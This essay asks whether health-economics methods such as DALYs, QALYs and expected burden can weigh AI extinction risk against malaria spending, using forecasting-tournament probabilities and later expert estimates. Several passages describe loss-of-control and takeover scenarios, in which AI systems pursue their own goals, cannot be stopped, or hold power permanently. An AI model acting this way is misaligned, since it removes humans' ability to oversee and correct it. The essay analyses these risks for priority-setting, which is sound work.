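# Can global health priority-setting methods handle low-probability civilizational risks like AI?

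## How health budgets are set, and what is claimed about AI

Priority-setting in global health means deciding which diseases and programmes to fund when there isn't enough money for all of them. Governments, international agencies and charities do this largely by calculating how many years of healthy life a problem takes from people and how much it costs to save one of those years. Epidemiologists and economists developed these methods for problems such as malaria and heart disease, which kill people every year and for which there are records. Some AI researchers and funders now argue that advanced artificial intelligence might kill every human being, and that part of charitable donations should go toward making this less likely. Nothing like this has ever happened, so it is far from obvious that the same methods can also assess this risk.

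At least one funder, the San Francisco philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, has to divide its money between global health and work on the dangers of AI. In August 2026 it announced its largest grant ever, $276 million, shared with the charity evaluator GiveWell, for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Coefficient Giving, 2026). GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that the money will buy 92 million insecticide-treated nets and avert about 67,000 deaths, which works out at roughly $4,100 a death. Coefficient Giving's fund for work on AI dangers had made more than 480 grants by March 2026, according to a copy of the fund's page on Longterm Wiki, but the deaths averted by those grants cannot be measured with household surveys.

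The funder does not try to rank the two on one scale. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes dividing its money among several sets of assumptions about what does good, one of which favours evidence and measurable gains while another aims at "low-probability but high-impact events". Funders in effective altruism, the movement that tries to find where a donation does the most good, commonly work this way. As *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* points out, they mostly fix a budget for each cause and look for the best grants within it, and they put little effort into comparing causes.

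### Counting healthy years

Most health comparisons use the disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY, which represents one year of healthy life lost. The World Health Organization's *Disease burden, 2000–2021* (2024) defines DALYs as the sum of years of life lost to early death and years of healthy life lost to disability. A person who dies at 30 and could have expected to reach 80 accounts for 50 years of life lost. Illness is weighted by severity, so ten years with a condition that removes a fifth of full health count as two DALYs. Using a single unit allows an agency to compare deaths from measles with blindness from cataracts, a pairing taken from Our World in Data's *Burden of disease*.

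The quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) measures health gained. One QALY is one year lived in full health. A 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives the example of Helen, an invented 55-year-old patient who is in persistent pain, is often anxious, and needs help washing and dressing. Her health scores 0.61 on a standard questionnaire, where 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to being dead. Without treatment, she would live three more years, or 1.83 QALYs (3 × 0.61). A new treatment would raise her score to 0.97 and let her live five years, or 4.85 QALYs (5 × 0.97), a gain of 3.02 QALYs.

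Helen's benefit from treatment can also be measured in DALYs. If a score of 0.61 means a loss of 0.39 for each year lived, then without treatment she loses 3 × 0.39 = 1.17 years to illness, plus two years from dying sooner. With treatment, she loses 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 years. Treatment therefore averts 3.02 DALYs, the same as the number of QALYs gained. The two figures seldom match exactly in real studies, because the two systems score illness differently, but a DALY averted and a QALY gained represent roughly the same benefit, counted as loss avoided or as health gained.

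### What a healthy year costs

Cost per DALY averted is the extra cost of a programme divided by the DALYs it prevents, both measured against what would have happened otherwise. In Tanzania, Mosha, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness against malaria...*, randomly assigned 84 villages and groups of hamlets to one of four kinds of net. Two years later, 45.8% of the children tested in places with standard nets had a malaria infection, compared with 25.6% in places with nets that carried a second insecticide, chlorfenapyr. The newer nets cost $2,894 more per 10,000 people and averted 152 more DALYs, so each DALY averted cost about $19. The uncertainty interval is wide, from $1 to $105, partly because the researchers counted infections directly but had to model the DALYs.

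That $19 figure is for replacing an ordinary net with a better one. Conteh, Shuford and colleagues (2021), in *Costs and Cost-Effectiveness of Malaria Control Interventions*, found that providing nets rather than no nets cost a median of $44.51 per DALY averted and about $1,282 per death averted, in 2018 dollars, across several African settings.

GiveWell's $4,100 a death is more than three times the review's figure. Part of the gap probably lies in what GiveWell tries to count, which is what happens because of its own money. Its sum for Uganda, in GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), starts from $1 million. At about $22 for each additional child under five sleeping under a net, that reaches some 45,000 children, and each net protects for about two years. Without nets, 0.64% of such children die each year of malaria and the conditions it worsens. Nets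 cut that rate by 51%. So:

45,000 × 2 × 0.0064 × 0.51 ≈ 290 deaths averted, or about $3,400 each.

GiveWell then makes several adjustments, including a 32% reduction because other funders might have paid for the nets anyway, and arrives at around $5,000. By the same reasoning, about 46 million of the 92 million nets bought in Congo would not otherwise have reached anyone.

Even these numbers are uncertain. GiveWell estimates the share of Congolese children who die before their fifth birthday by averaging figures of 6.8%, 9.0% and 9.3% from three sources. It thinks its estimate of malaria's contribution to those deaths could be off by 30% in either direction. But people can check the steps in this calculation, and sometimes they do. Before making the grant, GiveWell compared its predictions for earlier net campaigns in Congo with a national survey. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant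 to Date* reports that infections fell by about as much as it had predicted.

### Who uses these tools

WHO publishes DALY estimates by cause, country, age and sex. They show, for example, that the burden of diabetes and of Alzheimer's disease more than doubled between 2000 and 2021. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, produces a separate set of estimates, the Global Burden of Disease study, which is the source of the 6.8% in GiveWell's average. Both sets show where health is being lost but include no cost data.

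National health technology agencies assess whether treatments are worth their price. In England, NICE advises the National Health Service on which treatments to pay for. It compares a new medicine's extra cost per QALY with a range that is now £25,000 to £35,000. It recommends about 91% of the medicines it evaluates, around 70 a year. POST cites a 2026 review in which 15 of 19 high-income countries used QALYs in such decisions. Poorer countries have fewer people to do this work. India's agency completed 30 assessments in four years for a population of 1.4 billion, according to *New AI Philanthropy Should Fund Country Health Partnerships, Not Just Interventions*, from the think tank Center for Global Development.

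Charitable funders adapt these tools. GiveWell measures benefits against the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year, rather than relying on plain DALYs. In its 2023 analysis of nets, it valued averting the death of a child under five at 116 of these units and the death of someone older at 73. Coefficient Giving does use DALYs, but converts them into dollars to compare health with income. Funders' choice of method may soon matter much more, since the AI boom could produce between $37 billion and $100 billion of philanthropic spending a year, according to CGD.

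A large health burden does not by itself justify spending. A disease might take millions of healthy years and have no remedy that money can buy, so the same money could do more good against a much smaller problem with a cheap cure. Pratt, Sheehan and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the ethics of global health research priority-setting*, similarly complain that global priorities for medical research often follow burden alone. Participants in their workshop also wanted to weigh need, equity, cost-effectiveness and the research's chance of success. So showing that AI ranks high among threats to health would not establish whether the next dollar should be spent on it.

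### Putting a chance into the sum

Health funders already account for probability, usually by calculating expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* describes the funder's minimum return as roughly one year of healthy life for every $50 spent. The funder will accept either a near-certain return of 3,000 times its money or a 10% chance of 30,000 times, since both have the same expected value.

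One of its examples is a cheap scanner for detecting lead in paint. The scanner does good only if regulators validate it, use it, and then get lead out of the paint on sale. Coefficient Giving put a probability on each step and estimated an expected 23,000 years of healthy life for $350,000, or about $15 per healthy year. The project might well achieve nothing. Paying for something that may fail is therefore ordinary practice in global health, and a low chance of success doesn't by itself put AI beyond these methods. But lead poisoning, unlike an AI catastrophe, is already harming people whom researchers can count.

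Extinction risk is the probability that every human dies within a stated period. The period is easy to leave out, but it matters because risk accumulates. A 1% risk every year becomes about a 50% risk over 70 years, which is far higher than a 1% risk over a whole century.

Extinction also differs from a catastrophe with survivors. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second war is about 1% worse if only people alive today count, but enormously worse if all the generations who would have come afterwards count too. Nearly all the special weight that some people give to extinction comes from those later generations, and philosophers disagree about whether to count them. 80,000 Hours mostly writes about existential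 risk, a wider term that covers any permanent loss of civilisation's potential, including a future in which humans survive under conditions they can't escape. A probability for one of these events can't be used for another, so anyone reading figures about AI has to check which event they describe.

### The claims about AI

In 2023 a group of leading AI scientists and company executives signed a public statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Such statements mainly reflect two fears. The first is misuse, in which a person, group or state uses AI to kill on a vast scale, for instance by using it to help make a biological weapon. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems more capable than people pursue their own aims and nobody can stop them. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, raised both in testimony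 to a Canadian parliamentary committee, available on openparliament.ca, and traced the worry about control back to Alan Turing in 1951. The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* also lists accidents and the erosion of safety standards as companies or states compete.

In *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, the economists Noy and Uher (2022) urged other economists to study misaligned AI (AI whose aims differ from those its makers intended), along with solar flares, super-volcanoes and pandemics. They give all four a "non-trivial" probability and think any of them could bring humanity close to extinction. 80,000 Hours goes further and ranks the risks of advanced AI, including loss of control, as the world's most pressing problems.

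Misuse of AI is much easier to fit into a health ranking than loss of control, and it was malicious AI that a Lancet Commission ranked alongside obesity and war in October 2026. An engineered epidemic is still an epidemic, so doctors would know how to classify the deaths, and there would quite possibly be survivors. Loss of control has no precedent. The arguments that it is a risk concern how future systems might behave, and death records provide no direct evidence about that.

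### What a comparison needs

To compare the nets with the AI work, a funder needs to know the size of the loss, its probability, and the effect of spending on it, and needs a rule for choosing between the results. For malaria in Congo, the probability is hardly in question, because children will certainly die of the disease next year. Trials and surveys provide estimates of the effect of spending, and the rule is a limit on the cost per healthy year of life gained.

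All four are in dispute for AI, but simple arithmetic gives a rough threshold for comparison. To match the 67,000 deaths that the nets should avert, $276 million spent on AI would have to lower the probability of extinction by 67,000 divided by the roughly 8 billion people now alive, which is about 0.0008 percentage points, or one chance in 120,000. This counts only the deaths of people now alive and ignores that a young child loses more years of life than an average adult.

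This may seem a small effect to expect from so much money, but it is also far too small for anyone to observe, before or after the grant. The true effect could be zero, or even negative if the work helped companies build dangerous systems sooner. A funder who maximises expected value will back the AI work if their honest guess is above one in 120,000. A funder who wants evidence that a programme works, or who thinks that children who will otherwise die next year have a stronger claim, may buy the nets even if their guess is ten times that.

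## Whether a disaster that has not happened can have a disease burden

The Global Burden of Disease study is the usual source for the size of a health loss. Its latest edition, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong, Santomauro and colleagues, 2025), estimated that the world lost 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023 (uncertainty interval 2.57 to 3.08 billion). Early death accounts for about 1.81 billion of them, and illness and disability for the other 990 million. Extinction from AI adds nothing to that total, and would add nothing even if everyone on the research team thought it likely, because of how the team calculates its estimates.

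### From a death to a number of years

The best evidence of why people die is a country's register of deaths, but many countries' registers are incomplete. The researchers also use police records, cancer registries, surveys and verbal autopsies, which are interviews with relatives about a dead person's last illness. For the 2023 edition they had 55,761 sources, according to the companion paper on deaths, *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (2025). Much of this material needs correcting. Some death certificates give a cause that is too vague or can't have started the illness, and the researchers reassign those deaths to more likely causes. They discard any source that misses more than half of the deaths in a place.

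Statistical models fill the remaining gaps. For 214 of the 292 causes, the team tries many models, checks how well each predicts data not used to fit it, and combines the results. This produces a figure for every country and age group, including those with no records. The figures can be very uncertain. Malaria caused an estimated 51.6 million DALYs in 2023, with an interval of 21.4 million to 94.4 million. Still, the models extrapolate from deaths that someone recorded.

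The researchers then convert each death into the number of years that a person of that age could have expected to live, according to a reference life table. The table combines the lowest death rates found in any country at each age, and it applies everywhere, so a girl who dies at five is counted as losing the same number of years in Chad as in Japan. About 60 million people died in 2023, losing roughly 30 years each on average. Earlier editions of the study also counted future years for less and gave some ages extra weight, but the current one does neither.

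Measuring a death by the years of life lost assumes that death is bad for the person who dies. In *The badness of death and priorities in health*, Solberg and Gamlund (2016) defend this assumption against Epicureans, who hold that death can't harm people because they no longer exist to experience it. On the Epicurean view, a death is bad only for family, friends and society. Solberg and Gamlund reply that something can be bad for us without our experiencing it, as a cancer is before anyone detects it. The dispute matters more for extinction than for malaria, because extinction leaves no family or friends behind. An Epicurean could count the fear and pain of the dying but would find hardly any loss in the deaths themselves.

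### Illness and risk factors

For illness, the researchers multiply the number of people who have a condition by its disability weight, the share of full health that it takes away. They also adjust for people who have several conditions at once. The weak point is the data on severity, because other countries have so little of it that the researchers rely largely on a few surveys in Australia and the United States to estimate what share of cases are mild or severe for most conditions that vary in severity.

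The study also attributes much of the burden to 88 risk factors, such as smoking and air pollution. For each factor, the researchers compare the actual world with an imaginary one in which everyone's exposure is at the least harmful level. That level is zero for smoking but not for blood pressure. If ideal blood pressure for everyone would reduce stroke's 157 million DALYs by 40%, for example, they would attribute that 40%, or about 63 million DALYs, to high blood pressure. Adding up such shares across diseases, Hay and colleagues attribute 8.4% of all DALYs to high blood pressure and about 45% to the 88 factors together.

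### Why AI scores zero

The disease burden tally includes a cause only if it has already killed people or made them ill. If a self-driving car kills someone, the death counts as a road injury. Extinction from AI has not happened, so no category includes deaths from it, and the models have no data to extrapolate from.

The method used for risk factors such as smoking can't assign a disease burden to an AI disaster that hasn't happened. It estimates how much healthier people would be in an imaginary world without the risk factor, and expresses the difference as a share of the existing burden. Here the existing burden is zero, so any share of it is also zero. The comparison also suits AI poorly because, unlike removing smoking, removing AI would take away whatever it contributes to health, for example through new drugs.

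COVID-19 shows that a disease's past burden can be a poor guide to its future burden. Its 2010 entry in the study's table of years lost to illness is "NA", for not applicable. Deaths worldwide then rose from 55.2 million in 2019 to 65.9 million in 2021. This does not make the 2010 estimates wrong. Hay and colleagues describe their work as a "global audit of the state of world health", and an audit covers what has happened. Preparing for a disaster can still be necessary when its measured burden is zero.

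### Putting the probability back in

The solution is to calculate an expected burden, which is the DALYs an event would cause multiplied by the probability that it happens. The loss from extinction is simple to estimate. About 8.2 billion people are alive, with perhaps 50 years left on average, so extinction would lose about 410 billion life-years. That is nearly 150 times the entire global burden of disease in 2023.

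The figure of 50 years is, if anything, slightly low, because half of all people are younger than about 31 and Solberg and Gamlund assume a life span of 86, in line with the burden study. The figure is well above the 30 years lost in an average death today because most people who die now are old, while extinction would kill people of every age. The 410 billion excludes people who would have been born after the disaster.

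In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 0.4% among superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and about 3% among AI specialists. We use both figures here.

410 billion × 0.004 ≈ 1.6 billion DALYs

410 billion × 0.03 = 12.3 billion DALYs

Burden studies measure DALYs per year, so the totals have to be divided by the roughly 75 years left in the century. This gives about 22 million DALYs a year at the lower probability and 164 million at the higher. The table compares these figures with what Hay and colleagues found for 2023.

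| Cause | DALYs a year (millions) |
|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 193 |
| Neonatal disorders | 170 |
| **Extinction from AI, at 3% by 2100 (expected)** | **164** |
| Stroke | 157 |
| Malaria | 51.6 |
| Interpersonal violence | 30.2 |
| **Extinction from AI, at 0.4% by 2100 (expected)** | **22** |
| Meningitis | 17.5 |

At a probability of 3%, extinction from AI would be the third-largest cause of lost health in the world. At a little under 1% it would equal malaria, and at 0.4% it would rank below violence and above meningitis. Even at 0.4%, and without counting future generations, it would be a substantial health problem by ordinary standards.

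However, the ranking depends on when the risk is assumed to fall. Spreading it evenly over 75 years is convenient, but many people who worry about AI expect the danger to come much sooner. If the whole 0.4% falls in the next 20 years, the expected burden over that period is 82 million DALYs a year, more than road injuries cause. If the total risk is 3%, the burden is 615 million a year, over three times that of heart disease. In each case, the probability of extinction by 2100 is the same as when the risk is spread over 75 years.

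The multiplication also works for any disaster that someone can put a number on, whatever the number's quality. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reviews two cases whose numbers differ in quality. One is extinction from natural causes such as asteroids or supervolcanoes. Researchers used the long survival of humans and their close relatives to calculate that such causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending the species in any year. The expected burden is then at most about 470,000 DALYs a year, less than a hundredth of malaria's. Modern civilisation may be more fragile than small bands of early humans were, but this is still a reasonably well-supported estimate of the burden of something that has never happened.

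The other case is a particle collider in the United States that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Published estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million. With today's population, those probabilities give expected burdens of 4.1 million and 8,200 life-years. When the loss is this large, the estimate depends almost entirely on the probability. AI is closer to the collider than to the asteroid, because our species' long survival is not evidence about the risk from a new technology.

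### Where the repair works best

Pandemic influenza is the most favourable case for expected burden, because it is rare and deadly but has happened repeatedly. Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, borrowed their method from insurers, who have to price floods that may not come for decades. An insurer can do this without knowing when the next flood will come, as long as it has a curve that gives the yearly probability of exceeding each level of damage.

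Fan and colleagues went back to the 1700s to draw such a curve for influenza. Six pandemics since then each killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population, which would be 2 to 6 million people in 2017. The 1918 pandemic killed at least 20 million of the world's 1.83 billion people, or 1.1%. The true figure is probably higher, since India alone lost 14 million people and had only 18% of the world's population. Modelling for the insurance industry put the chance of another pandemic on that scale at between 0.5% and 1% a year. Fan and colleagues fitted their curve for more severe pandemics to the output of earlier models.

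They measured severity, s, in extra deaths per 10,000 people. The yearly probability of a pandemic worse than s is

r(s) = [1 + m(1 − f)s]^(−1 − 1/(1 − f))

where m sets the average and f sets how quickly the probability falls as severity rises. They estimated f at −2, which means a very fat tail: among severe pandemics, one twice as deadly is only about 2.5 times less likely. On an exponential curve the probability would drop away much faster, and the worst cases would hardly matter.

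The area under the curve is the expected severity in any one year. It comes to 0.98 deaths per 10,000 people, of which 0.93 are from severe pandemics and 0.05 from moderate ones. For the world's population in 2015, that is about 720,000 expected deaths a year. Fan and colleagues then valued the deaths in money, using evidence of what people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying, and added lost income. The expected loss was about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of global income. As a share of national income, it was largest in lower-middle-income countries, at 1.6%, and smallest in rich ones, at a little over 0.3%. Earlier estimates that counted only lost income averaged about $80 billion.

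If each of those 720,000 deaths meant 30 lost years of life, the average in the burden study, pandemic influenza would have an expected burden of about 22 million DALYs a year. This happens to match the figure for AI at 0.4%, but the influenza figure is much more trustworthy because it is based on seven pandemics with rough death counts, and no comparable series exists for AI.

Yet the influenza figure also relies on more than the historical record. A pandemic like that of 1918 would have killed 21 to 33 million people in 2015. With the higher number and a probability of 1% a year, the expected toll is 330,000 deaths a year, less than half of the 720,000. The rest comes from other points on the fitted curve, including pandemics worse than any in the record. Fan and colleagues call their estimates "relatively crude" for this reason, though they think their assumptions are conservative.

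Work since COVID-19 points to risks of a similar size. *Global health 2050* (2024) is by the Lancet Commission on Investing in Health, a different body from the commission that ranked AI. It put the chance of a pandemic killing at least 10 million people by 2035 at more than one in three, and the chance of one killing at least 100 million by 2050 at up to one in seven. At one in seven, pandemics of the larger size alone would account for at least 550,000 expected deaths a year. The two groups could both be wrong, especially if they use similar models, but researchers can correct the curve as new outbreaks provide evidence.

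An agency that adds AI to a burden table on these terms would also have to add pandemic influenza, nuclear war and every other rare disaster with a defensible probability. Otherwise AI would be the only entry whose total includes deaths that haven't occurred.

### What the average hides

An estimated 51.6 million DALYs were lost to malaria in 2023, and the loss next year will be similar. The 22 million for AI is an average across possible outcomes, and no year will see a loss of that size. At a probability of 0.4%, there is a 249 in 250 chance that the century passes with no loss from AI and a 1 in 250 chance that everybody dies.

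Influenza has this feature too, in a milder form. Most years bring no pandemic, and severe pandemics account for about 95% of the expected deaths. But over several centuries, the average number of deaths per year should be close to the expected number, and an insurer can build up reserves in good years to pay for the bad ones. Extinction can happen only once and leaves nobody to pay, so the usual practical argument for using averages, that actual losses approach them in the long run, does not apply.

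Another argument for using them starts from the individual. It is hard to see why a 0.4% chance of dying from AI by 2100 should matter less to a particular person than the same chance of dying from something else, just because everyone else would die at the same moment. Health agencies don't ask whether the deaths they prevent would have happened together or separately. If they care about each person's risk, the expected burden already includes the information they need.

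Whether this is convincing depends on what else one thinks is at stake. A 0.4% chance that all 8.2 billion people die over the next 75 years has the same expected number of deaths as the certainty that 33 million people, chosen at random, die in separate accidents over that period. But after the accidents there would still be hospitals and a next generation to learn from what went wrong. Some people will think the risk to everyone is worse for this reason, while others will prefer it because most likely nobody would die. A health agency that publishes only the expected burden treats the two as equally bad without discussing these differences.

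Using the average also removes a useful check. If a ministry overestimates the burden of malaria by half, later surveys should show the error. But extinction will most likely not happen whether the ministry estimated its probability correctly or overestimated it tenfold.

### Losses that aren't ill health

Even with an accurate probability estimate, DALYs leave out some of what people fear from AI. They measure health loss in individuals, and a catastrophe could do lasting damage to things other than individual health.

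DALYs would capture only part of the harm from a collapse that left survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a model in which a nuclear war between the United States and Russia kills more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, though other modellers expect much less smoke and therefore milder effects. If an AI-driven catastrophe did something similar, DALYs would include the dead, as well as newborns who died later because there were no hospitals, although those deaths would be listed under neonatal disorders. DALYs would not include the loss of courts, schools, savings or scientific knowledge, except where it harmed someone's health. Fan and colleagues could include lost income only because they were working in dollars.

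Collapse could even distort the unit of disease burden. The reference life table is based on the lowest death rates in any country. If death rates rose everywhere and researchers rebuilt the table from the new figures, life expectancies in the table would fall, and each death would count as fewer years lost than it does now. To avoid this, researchers would have to choose to keep the old table.

DALYs do not count permanent loss of freedom. If AI systems, or a government that controlled them, took power permanently but kept everyone fed and gave them excellent medical care, the burden in DALYs would be zero, or less than zero if people lived longer than they do today. Many writers on existential risk would regard this outcome as one of the worst possible. Disability weights would not reflect the loss of freedom, because they come from surveys in which people judge which of two described individuals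 is healthier, and a prisoner can be perfectly healthy.

Researchers could invent a weight for captivity, perhaps by asking people how many years of healthy life they would give up to avoid it. The result might be informative, but it would no longer measure health. Stroke and malaria, which also deprive people of independence and income, would need new weights on the same basis before anyone could compare them with AI.

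## Where the probabilities of AI extinction come from

An estimate of expected burden is only as reliable as the probability it uses. The probabilities behind the figures for AI, 0.4% and 3%, come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The Lancet Commission that ranked AI in October 2026 used the same two numbers. Since the tournament ended, AI has advanced much faster than most participants expected, and some prominent researchers have given far higher estimates.

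### The 2022 tournament

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 subject experts (Anderson, *Is The World Ending?*, 2026). They worked through 59 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the rounds. Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put them into online groups of only superforecasters or only experts, and later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group. Participants could revise their forecasts after each round of argument, and they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

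The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they gave prizes for persuasive written reasoning and rewarded participants who correctly guessed what the others would forecast. Participants who were good at this guessing tended to give lower risks of extinction. The lower estimates might therefore be more accurate, but superforecasters' advantage in guessing came mostly from predicting other superforecasters, who are a small group and often talk to one another.

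The median superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. A fall in the world's population to below 5,000 counted as extinction. Superforecasters also gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, meaning an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, so they expected most AI catastrophes to leave many survivors. Several teams wrote that killing everybody would be extremely hard. One pointed to the two million people who live in the Sahara, and others doubted that an AI would hunt down remote tribes that posed no threat to it.

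Experts and superforecasters differed most on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks...”* reports that the median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Their estimates for catastrophe were 20% and 9%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since nobody would be around in 2100 to embarrass them if their forecasts were wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The format may also have been partly responsible. In a comment under the Forecasting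 Research Institute's announcement, one participant remembered spending 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback.

The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that movement tend to take AI risk seriously. The dropout rate was also higher for experts, at 51% compared with 19% for superforecasters. The experts who stayed may well have been more worried than those who left, which would raise the expert median, though it's hard to know by how much.

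The wording of a question can change the estimate even more than the choice of respondents. When the institute surveyed the general public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, and about 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and offered different examples. With the loss of 410 billion life-years calculated earlier, the first answer gives an expected burden of 273 million DALYs a year and the second gives fewer than 400. The effect is probably smaller for superforecasters and specialists, who are more used to thinking about small probabilities. But nobody ran the same experiment on the tournament's participants, and even a hundredth of that effect would move AI from near the top of a burden table to far below meningitis.

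### How the forecasts have held up

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. Across that result and three standard tests of language models, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts 24.6%.

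Forecasting errors have continued. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with events. It finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

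Todd also scored his own forecasts. He had expected AI to get 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but the score was 94% by September. However, Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now.

It's tempting to conclude that the superforecasters' 0.4% is worthless. But a forecast of extinction combines at least two judgements, one about how capable AI will become and another about what very capable AI will do:

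P(extinction) = P(very capable AI) × P(extinction, given very capable AI)

This leaves out extinction caused by less capable systems, which most participants thought unlikely. Maths scores are evidence about the first term but only weak evidence about the second.

A survey after the tournament allows a rough correction. It asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070, and defined this as AI that can cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy to a similar degree. On that assumption, the 78 superforecasters who answered raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%. The AI specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%, though only about 20 of them answered.

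By the group's own reasoning, a superforecaster who now expects such AI well before 2070 should therefore raise their probability of AI extinction to at least about 1%. That would more than double the expected burden of AI, to about 55 million DALYs a year, slightly more than malaria's. But the specialists' probability would still be six times as high, compared with nine times before, so most of the disagreement was about what powerful AI would do.

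The record gives no reason to prefer the specialists on that second judgement. The four AI results largely reflect a single surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend, and extinction has no trend to extend. Most importantly, participants who did well on the short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than those who did badly.

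So the misses show that the 0.4% is out of date, but not what should replace it. Participants submitted their last forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Another batch of questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have agreed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Newer and higher numbers

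In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on getting AI systems to do what people intend, wrote that there was a greater than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade. Maxwell (2026) adds in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger thought the risk from current systems was low. Anderson points out that Hubinger's figure is over three times the probability the tournament's AI specialists gave for the rest of the century. It is also more than 300 times the superforecasters' 0.03% estimate for extinction by 2050.

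At Hubinger's probability of 10%, the possible loss of 410 billion life-years within ten years is an expected loss of 4.1 billion DALYs a year, nearly one and a half times the burden of all the world's disease and injury. Anyone who believes that probability should regard AI as a larger health problem than all existing ones combined, which may be a reason both to act and to examine how Hubinger arrived at it.

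Two months later Paul Christiano gave a series of lectures in Toronto. He had helped develop the standard method of training AI with human feedback and had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the lectures' opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano put this at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he described the danger over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

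These are probabilities of takeover. Christiano uses the term to mean a world in which AI systems pursue their own goals and an ordinary person would have as little chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military. A takeover wouldn't have to kill anyone, but he thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the transition or soon after it. He would consider a takeover terrible even if everybody lived. Converting the probability of takeover into DALYs would also require an estimate of how many people would die if one happened. The Wells report doesn't give one, although it quotes Christiano telling the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them.

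Some estimates also combine extinction with other outcomes. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% probability to human extinction "or an equivalently bad outcome", depending on how the question was asked. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave an average probability of 5% to extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. In a 2020 book, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a 10% probability to existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years, which includes futures in which people survive. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists his estimate as a 10% probability of extinction from AI by 2100.

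| Who | Date | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI specialists (median) | 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Metaculus users (mean) | March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI | By 2100 | About 3% |
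| Toby Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 100 years | About 10% |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Above 10% |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | About 10% |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover, if development races ahead | 3 years | About 50% |

Only the first, third and sixth rows can be used directly to calculate expected burden, and the sixth is one person's opinion. People who work at AI companies know things about unreleased systems that outsiders don't, so their opinions deserve some attention. But they also chose to work on AI and hear mostly from others who did.

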